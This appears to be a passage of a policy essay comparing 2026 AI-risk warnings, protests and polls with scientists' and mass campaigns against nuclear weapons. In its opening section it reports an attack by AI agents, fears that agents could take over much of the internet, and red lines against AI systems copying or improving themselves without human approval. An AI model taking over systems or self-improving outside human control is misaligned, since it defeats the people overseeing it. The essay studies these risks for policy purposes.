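In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when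 the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now argued that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would be a much weaker commitment, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

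Automated research is also the subject of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published on 28 September. The paper examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The answer depends largely on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With this extra labour, each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

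Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other obstacle arose, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited. They also acknowledge that better software alone could not produce this acceleration if experiments need ever more compute as models grow, and that nobody knows whether they do. Nuclear winter research was in a similar position in 1983, when a simple model produced an extreme result from scarce data. If later estimates are milder, opponents will probably use them against the whole warning, even though governments would also find a fivefold acceleration hard to handle.

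The paper recommends that governments make companies report how much of their research is automated, develop ways to limit its speed, and prepare for emergencies. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published a summary under the same title, which adds that governments should develop verification tools before they need them for an international agreement.

### What officials did in response

On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a private briefing for members of Congress. The announced speakers were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Afterwards a reporter asked Hinton how long Congress had to act, and he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). Sanders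 had invited both parties, but Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Kennedy separately asked the Senate to pass, without a full debate, a bill meant to keep AI agents under human control, but another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it (SBS, *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실*, 2026).

President Trump had already said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that if Congress passed emergency legislation, "we will lose the race to China". But the Democratic leader in the Senate demanded a classified briefing, a Republican congresswoman called for a special session, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that no bill was close to becoming law before members left to campaign for the November elections.

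Altman and Amodei also took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, where the United States opposed any global regulator. Johnson joined Trump and the AI executives at the White House on 29 September, the day of the accord, but promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The experts got part of what they asked for. The accord includes outside auditors, and the US–China dialogue and incident channel followed within two weeks of Amodei's essay. The warnings did not necessarily lead to the dialogue, since officials had prepared it for Xi's visit. By November Amodei was also asking for laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require independent testing and set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He still rejects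 a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Agreement among experts, and access to government

Nuclear scientists disagreed about policy and about some effects of the bomb, but after Hiroshima nobody doubted that it worked. AI experts disagree about whether the danger exists. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed such fears. He took no part in the September paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes.

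Some policy researchers accept part of the warning. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say it is unclear how far automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be, and they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They still want governments to prepare, partly by developing verification technology, because a slowdown will be impossible to arrange without it. This is sensible, since verification tools would be useful across a wide range of risk estimates.

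During the Cold War, the government held the nuclear secrets, and scientists needed a security clearance to give useful advice. Now much of the data governments need about AI exists only inside private companies, as Chan and colleagues point out. Employees who want to share it may face legal risks. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

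The heads of AI companies have the easiest access to the president, and they negotiated the accord with his officials. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, met mostly members of the opposition. Eisenhower's science advisers worked in the White House and, unlike the company heads, did not sell the technology they advised on.

### The charge that companies warn in their own interest

Critics accuse AI executives of using warnings to sell their products. A claim that a model could endanger humanity also implies that it is very capable, which appeals to investors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions people who read the essay as "a marketing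 ploy ahead of the IPO".

A related charge is *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of this. His essay lends the charge some support, since it promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and the leading companies would stay ahead if every company slowed down equally.

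Other critics believe the warnings are sincere but object that the companies keep building what they warn about. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in Persuasion that Altman has repeatedly called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's survival while describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to set an example on safety also pushes its competitors to race.

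The main reply is that many people who give the same warning would not profit from it. Hinton and Bengio work at universities and research institutes. Four of the paper's 22 authors list Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft as an affiliation. (A Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, also describes Dawn Song as a vice-president at Meta, but the paper lists only her university.) Employees who signed the July letter may own shares that would lose value if governments slowed their company down.

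Nuclear scientists had interests of their own. American weapons laboratories depended on testing, and Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos, later said that he and his counterpart at Livermore had turned President Carter against a complete test ban in 1978. Their interest gave Carter good reason to ask other experts, though it did not make their technical claims false. Governments could treat AI companies the same way. Amodei's predictions about dangerous agents and his assurances that careful companies can make the risks very small both deserve checking by people who do not work for him.

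The embedded evaluators could provide some of that checking. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators will weaken the charge of self-interest only if they can publish findings that hurt the company and the company can't dismiss them for it.

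### Contact between Western and Chinese scientists

Cold War scientists succeeded most clearly when they worked with the other side, but the AI warnings of 2026 came almost entirely from one side. The September paper lists no Chinese institution among its author affiliations. The July letter came from employees of companies that compete with China's. Amodei wants coordination with China but also tighter limits on its access to chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked his essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", in a passage that Alberto quotes.

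Western and Chinese scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the closest equivalent to Pugwash. Its leading members include Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Each of its first four meetings ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
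| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including no AI system that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Plans for emergencies, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers, and red lines that outsiders can verify |

The Beijing statement cited Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments as a model. One of its signers, Xue Lan, leads a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, so the group has a route to officials. We don't know whether anyone in Beijing has the influence Velikhov had with Gorbachev, and it would be hard to find out before the archives open. No government has adopted the red lines in a treaty.

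The dialogues have produced statements but no joint monitoring like the seismometers of 1986. The closest equivalent would be joint trials of monitoring devices in commercial data centres. These would be harder to arrange because a device inside a data centre could expose a company's secrets, whereas a seismometer near a test site reveals little about a bomb's design. US export controls could also make sharing some of the equipment illegal.

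Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts and more discussion between AI and nuclear weapons specialists. They expect the main obstacles to be political, so they think nuclear specialists can help turn the technical work into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. They advise researchers to prepare now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to help lead arms control research because they think today's diplomats and inspectors are not ready for AI in weapons. The proposals complement each other because AI researchers know what a device could measure and nuclear specialists know which measurements governments have accepted.

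Discussion among Western experts alone would improve the proposals, but it would not show what China might accept. The seismologists who prepared the test-ban network worked with Soviet colleagues. Their Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976 and kept designing and testing ways to share data through long periods when nobody was negotiating a complete test ban. When governments opened negotiations in 1994, the group was already preparing a worldwide trial of the system.

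## What mass campaigns against nuclear weapons achieved

Millions of people without technical training marched, signed petitions and voted against nuclear weapons, while scientists worked through advisers and conferences. A campaign against radioactive fallout preceded the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The freeze campaign of the early 1980s never got the agreement it asked for, but the superpowers later made deep cuts that went well beyond a freeze. A third campaign led to a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

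### Fallout and baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. By the following year, a Japanese petition against hydrogen bombs had collected more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of the country's population.

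In the United States, people worried mostly about milk. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 29 years that the body treats like calcium. Rain carried it onto grass that cows ate, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their bones and teeth.

In December 1958 a citizens' group in St. Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth. These teeth form around the time of birth, so a tooth that a seven-year-old lost in 1959 showed how much strontium-90 had been in the local diet in about 1952. In November 1961 Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science*, showing that strontium-90 had risen through the early 1950s. The survey eventually collected some 320,000 teeth. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The survey measured a danger that people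 could not see, and any family could contribute a tooth, but it measured only exposure and did not show that any child had become ill.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, introduced itself in 1957 with a full-page newspaper advertisement. By the next summer it had about 25,000 members in 130 local groups, and its main demand was an end to nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. On 1 November, some 50,000 women in 60 American cities, by the organisers' estimate, left their homes and jobs for a day to protest under the name Women Strike for Peace. Many spoke as worried mothers, which made it harder for opponents to dismiss them as communists.

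### How Kennedy won the Senate vote

When Kennedy's negotiators returned from Moscow with a test ban treaty in the summer of 1963, he could not count on the Senate to approve it. Letters to Congress ran about 15 to 1 against it. In August he met Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the anti-nuclear group SANE and had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. A new Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban bought advertisements and recruited business leaders, unions and churches. By September, polls showed roughly 80% of Americans in favour of the treaty.

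Kennedy also had to satisfy his generals. He promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better ways to detect Soviet cheating. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Linus Pauling the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty. His account carries weight because he saw the decision from inside. But the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, and leaving out underground tests let them set aside their dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The treaty banned the tests that put radioactive strontium in milk, and the campaign's influence is easier to see in that choice.

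An explosion deep underground melts the surrounding rock, which cools and traps most of the radioactive particles. By moving tests underground, the treaty could therefore end the fallout that parents feared with little effect on military programs. The United States alone tested about twice as many weapons after the treaty as before it. Children born in 1968 had about half as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1963, even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere.

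As milk became less contaminated, campaigners had no comparable danger to show the public, and those who wanted all testing to stop lost their best argument. SANE lost members and income, and both it and Women Strike for Peace turned to the Vietnam War. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) describes a movement that rose and fell for years afterwards and grew sharply again only at the end of the 1970s. But holding out for a complete ban might have achieved nothing, because the dispute over inspections was unresolved.

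### The nuclear freeze

By 1980 SALT II had stalled in the Senate, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and both superpowers were planning new missiles. That April Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, published a four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft built to carry them. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that peace groups were then demanding that the United States stop alone. Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organisations, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics only at the end.

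Supporters of a nuclear freeze in western Massachusetts put it on the local ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, these included 30 of the 33 towns that voted for Reagan that day. The freeze campaign's organisers set up their headquarters in St. Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups, to look as mainstream as possible.

The campaign grew partly because Reagan's government increased spending on nuclear weapons and some of its officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. According to The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, one of them said that everybody would make it if there were "enough shovels to go around" to dig shelters.

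On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn a nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate. It won in nine states, and Wittner counts only three local defeats. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% of Americans in favour of a freeze and 20% against.

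Churches gave the campaign much of its reach. The Catholic bishops endorsed a halt to the arms race, which worried the White House because Catholic voters had helped elect Reagan. Jerry Falwell, a television preacher allied with Reagan, attacked "freezeniks" in newspaper advertisements, but a Gallup poll found that evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by more than three to one. City councils, nurses, teachers and 25 national unions also supported a freeze.

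California's vote was much closer than the national polls, at 52% to 48%. Supporters had collected more than 750,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertising. In one advertisement, the actors Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon threatened each other with matches while standing in gasoline. Opponents replied with Charlton Heston, who warned that the Soviet Union would cheat and that nobody could verify a freeze. Maar reports that some local activists resented the money spent on television because it did not build groups that could later pressure a member of Congress.

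### Congress and the 1984 election

Congress gave the freeze campaign less than its support in polls suggested. In December 1982 it held up money for producing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign and called the delay the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but it was not binding and let the US and Soviet governments decide when and how to freeze. Congress approved money for the MX within weeks, and the Senate rejected the resolution that November.

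The White House had been working against the campaign since early 1982. Reagan's officials lobbied in the states that were voting, and Reagan claimed foreign agents had helped start the movement. The FBI found no evidence that Moscow controlled it. In private, his aides discussed borrowing the movement's appeal. One wrote that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it used the word "freeze". The Federation of American Scientists (1982) thought officials could no longer use the word, because they had already complained that a freeze would lock in the Soviet advantage in Europe.

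Reagan found another answer in March 1983, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. It let him promise safety from nuclear war without stopping any weapons programme. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous July as an effective reply to the freeze.

Every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed a freeze, yet Reagan won 49 states. *The New Nuclear Debates* (Crisis Magazine, 1984) had reported by June that nuclear weapons were not catching on as an election issue. Many voters supported a freeze but cared more about other things, and Reagan was by then talking about peace himself. Randy Kehler, who had organised the first ballot measure, later regretted relying on politicians who mainly wanted to express their opposition to Reagan. The movement had also become identified with one party.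 It shrank quickly and merged with SANE in 1987.

### Protests against new missiles in Europe

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles there from 1983, unless the two sides reached an agreement first. Many Europeans feared that the new missiles would make their countries targets and tempt the superpowers to fight a nuclear war in Europe, and they demanded that NATO cancel the deployment.

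About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981 and 400,000 in Amsterdam a month later. In October 1983, some 550,000 demonstrated in The Hague, in a country of 14 million, and more than a million protested across West Germany. The Dutch campaign collected 3.75 million signatures.

The first missiles still arrived in Britain and West Germany that November, after voters in both countries had re-elected governments that supported the deployment. The protests may have had more effect in the Netherlands, where the government did not agree to accept its share of the missiles until November 1985. The INF Treaty then made the Dutch missiles unnecessary before any arrived.

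### Why Reagan changed course

Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated, but he signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | About 300,000 people protest in Bonn |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own; talks begin |
| March 1982 | Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announce a freeze resolution |
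| April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| June 1982 | The New York march; talks on long-range weapons begin |
| March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces his missile shield |
| October 1983 | Reagan suggests to his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons |
| November 1983 | NATO's missiles arrive; Soviet negotiators walk out |
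| January 1984 | Reagan gives a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election |
| January 1985 | The Soviet Union agrees to new talks |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik but fail to agree |
| December 1987 | They sign the INF Treaty |

Wittner thinks public pressure forced Reagan to change first his language and then his policy. Maar reaches a similar conclusion from White House files, in which aides treated the movement as a threat to Reagan's re-election. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) looks at how protest can affect a government that doesn't fear losing an election. Protest can shift the balance between factions in Congress, or supply ideas that officials take up for their own reasons.

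The case for the campaigns' influence is strongest for the start of talks. In a passage quoted by History News Network, Reagan recalled that Alexander Haig, his first secretary of state, wanted to begin negotiating soon, partly because of growing support for disarmament in West Germany and other European countries. Reagan had little reason to credit protesters, which makes his account more credible, and talks opened only weeks after the march in Bonn. The American freeze campaign cannot explain the talks because it had not yet become a national force.

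The change in Reagan's language is also consistent with the movement having had some influence. Five weeks after the two senators announced their resolution, he said that a nuclear war could not be won. That same month, his aides were discussing how to answer the movement. But the files show a government trying to manage public opinion, so they are better evidence that the movement changed what the government said than that it changed the government's aims. Eleven months after his statement, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and argued against a freeze in the same speech.

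The tone softened again in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so his leadership cannot explain the change. Several events in the preceding months are possible explanations. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and in November a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet intelligence. History News Network's *Washington Today Could Use a Dose of Reagan's Pragmatism* (2013) describes the period as a "war scare". Reagan had also seen an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". An election was approaching too, and some historians think Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. The timing is consistent with all of these explanations, and the film's influence is hard to separate from that of the freeze campaign because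 both grew out of the same public anxiety.

Soviet negotiators had little interest in the zero option in 1981, when NATO had no comparable missiles in place. The Washington Times (2004) argued that a successful freeze would have kept NATO's missiles out of Europe, left the Soviet Union with its SS-20s and almost certainly prevented the INF Treaty. This is a serious objection to the freeze as a policy, because the treaty traded one side's missiles for the other's, but it explains less about the treaty's timing. Soviet negotiators left the talks when NATO's missiles arrived and stayed away for over a year. They agreed to return before Gorbachev took over, which suggests that firmness had some effect, but they accepted nothing like the zero option until 1987.

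Gorbachev's decisions best explain that date. In February 1987 he stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to Reagan's missile shield, and he then accepted far stricter inspections than any earlier Soviet leader. Wittner replies that the Western peace movement had influenced Gorbachev, who said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev did meet the movement's leaders often, but he also had an interest in flattering a Western public he was trying to win over, so his statement is weaker evidence than Reagan's remark about Haig.

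Another explanation is that Soviet leaders could no longer afford the arms race. George Bush said of Reagan's military build-up, "The Russians couldn't keep up and it destroyed them," as quoted by ZNetwork. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s while the armed forces took a very large share of national output, so any leader had a reason to look for savings. But Gorbachev's three predecessors had the same reason and did not accept the zero option. The INF Treaty also saved little, because the missiles it eliminated had already been built.

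The campaigns probably helped start negotiations and change how Reagan spoke, but the terms and date of the treaty depended more on Gorbachev and on the missiles that protesters had tried to stop. By 1987 the freeze movement was too small to force anything on a president who could not run again. Two former officials who discussed Wittner's work at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, broadly accepted his argument but disputed important parts of it.

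### Krauthammer's attack on the freeze

The columnist Charles Krauthammer thought the freeze would weaken deterrence and delay arms control. Partisan Review (1986) quotes his complaint that it "seeks real reductions, but removes any leverage we might have to bring them about". After Reagan's death in 2004, he called the whole episode a "nuclear hysteria" and credited Reagan with facing down the Soviet Union, in a column HeraldNet published as *Critics' praise of Reagan rings hollow*.

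Forsberg had answered the charge about deterrence by arguing that neither country could disarm the other in a first strike, so the balance was stable and a good place to stop (quoted in The Texas Observer, 1982). This reasonably described the long-range arsenals, but it did not answer the objection about Europe, where the Soviet Union already had its new missiles and NATO did not.

In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) revived Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity" to criticise campaigners who want to freeze AI development and have taken the movement as their model. The Nation, by contrast, says the movement proved that a simple demand on both sides can move powerful countries if enough people support it. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Krauthammer was attacking the freeze as a treaty,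 while The Nation praises it as a way to put pressure on governments. A demand can work well as pressure and still make a poor treaty, but campaigners who choose such a demand have to be ready for a government to accept it.

### The ban treaty of 2017

The third campaign grew out of its organisers' frustration rather than a sudden scare. The five nuclear powers in the NPT had promised to negotiate towards disarmament but still had thousands of weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) started in Australia in 2007 and took the 1997 treaty against landmines as its example. Campaigners had won that treaty by talking about wounded civilians instead of military balance, and by going ahead without the largest powers.

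Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and food supplies. The Red Cross told governments that no country could cope with the casualties. By 2017 ICAN had more than 400 partner organisations in about 100 countries, but it organised nothing close to the size of the 1980s marches and depended more on friendly diplomats than on crowds.

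On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did not intend ever to join. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. More than 70 states have joined the treaty, none of them nuclear-armed.

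Supporters expected this and hoped the treaty would make the weapons shameful over time. There are a few signs that this is happening. For example, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of the treaty, and several have been adding weapons since. The freeze campaign could at least put pressure on the government it wanted to change, through elections and the defence budget. ICAN's strongest supporters were in countries whose voters cannot put that kind of pressure on the American, Russian or Chinese governments.

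### Testing public support for the ban

Surveys suggest that the treaty is popular even where governments reject it. About 75% of respondents in Japan wanted their country to join, according to Chugoku Shimbun's *75% of Japan's public backs TPNW, in poll by U.S. researchers* (2021). In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), the same researchers, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, tested how well such support survives criticism by surveying 1,219 Americans in August 2019. Some respondents read no criticism, while the others read one of three US government arguments against the treaty or learned that a social group opposed it.

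Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the original analysis, got the same results, and then compared women with men. Among people who read no criticism of the nuclear ban treaty, 72% of women and 58% of men wanted the United States to join it. The table shows how many percentage points each message raised or lowered support.

| Message | Everyone | Women | Men |
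|---|---|---|---|
| A social group opposes the treaty | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| The country needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| The treaty would undermine the NPT | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| The treaty has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |

With women and men weighted equally, about 65% of respondents supported joining the treaty before they read any criticism. Either of the two strongest arguments against joining would bring support below half. The argument about verification reduced support the most overall and was the only one that clearly reduced it among men. None of the messages much changed respondents' broader dislike of nuclear weapons, so they seem to have changed their minds about this treaty rather than its goal.

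The results by sex are less certain, because each figure comes from only about 120 people who read a given message. Daarstad and colleagues say men became more likely to support the treaty after reading about the NPT, but the 2.9-point rise is well within the margin of error. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) also wonder whether the 2019 results would hold after Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine.

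The experiment also presented criticism of the treaty without any reply from its supporters, which rarely happens in a real campaign. Reagan's officials spent much of 1982 telling Americans that a freeze was dangerous and impossible to verify, and national support for it was almost the same a year later. Local groups, churches and well-known speakers answered criticism of the freeze. Few Americans had heard of the ban treaty in 2019, so a government statement may have been the first thing many respondents learned about it.

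## Public campaigns on AI compared with the nuclear ones

Marches to stop or slow AI have so far drawn hundreds of people at a time, while the largest nuclear freeze march drew nearly a million. Local campaigns against data centres have achieved more, leading companies to abandon projects. But the campaigners mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills, which a company can reduce without slowing its AI research.

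### The marches and the October walkout

PauseAI, which formed in 2023 to demand a pause in frontier AI development, marched through London in late February 2026 with a newer group, Pull the Plug. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. The marchers included people who feared human extinction, illustrators who feared for their work and people worried about data centres.

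Stop the AI Race held four protests in San Francisco between March and November. In March, dozens of people walked between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask for a conditional pause (Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026)). More than 200 came in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, but only dozens in September (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026)). On 14 November, five days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, about 150 people demanded a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. Metro Libre's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports simultaneous protests in about 20 cities, including one of about 100 people in Paris.

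The "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October was spread much more widely. Protests took place in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a France 24 report. The organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only in late August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups and presents the New York march of 1982 as the model. Local stations in Boston, Colorado and Florida described speeches and rallies but gave no headcounts, so the total turnout is unknown. Matching the 1982 march relative to population would take almost 1.5 million people today.

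Petitions have attracted more people than marches. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The first signers included Prince Harry and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025), and more than 100,000 people later added their names. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so signature counts and march turnout reflect different levels of commitment.

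### Local opposition to data centres

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks American data centre projects that meet local opposition. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it counted $18 billion worth of blocked projects and $46 billion worth of delayed ones. In the next three months it counted $98 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed. These figures are the announced values of whole projects, some of which would have been blocked or delayed anyway.

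In September 2025 Google withdrew its plan for a data centre on 468 acres in Indianapolis just before the council was due to vote. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the next month. St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. In Tucson, Arizona, the council voted unanimously against a large project, but the developer kept pursuing the same site outside the city limits.

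Residents can hear a data centre and see their electricity bills, much as parents in the 1950s could understand that nuclear tests had put strontium in their children's milk. The comparison also suggests that AI companies could end the opposition by building in emptier places and paying for their own power, just as the superpowers moved their tests underground. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills. If other companies do the same, neighbours may lose interest even as training runs keep growing.

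### What polls find

Americans want more control over AI, but how many support a particular measure depends on the question.

| Measure | Question | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 (Gallup) | 80% agreed, 9% preferred speed |
| Pause | Pause some AI research | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 51% for, 25% against |
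| Ban, at least for now | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 64% agreed |
| International control | Set up an international agency to regulate large AI projects | 3,610 US adults, early 2024 (University of Maryland) | 77% for |

The third result comes from an organisation that campaigns for a ban, and it combines people who want to wait with people who never want the technology. The Maryland result is more informative than most because respondents read arguments on both sides before they answered. But the question was about an agency, and people may feel differently about a treaty that stops American companies from training new models. All four polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, so support may have grown since.

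Few people put AI near the top of their concerns. In December 1983, 24% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, more than named any other problem, according to The Nation. The share had nearly quadrupled since July, probably because the film *The Day After* had just aired on television. In Gallup's 2025 surveys, about 1% or fewer named technology of any kind. Among worries about AI, the public ranks the risk to human existence lowest, according to Seismic Foundation research cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Job losses seem to worry people much more. In the survey that France 24 cited on the day of the walkout, 71% of Americans expected AI to cause them.

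A politician can safely ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if none of them votes on it. The nuclear freeze campaign had this problem in 1984, when Reagan won re-election even though the freeze had support in the polls.

### The arguments over copying the freeze

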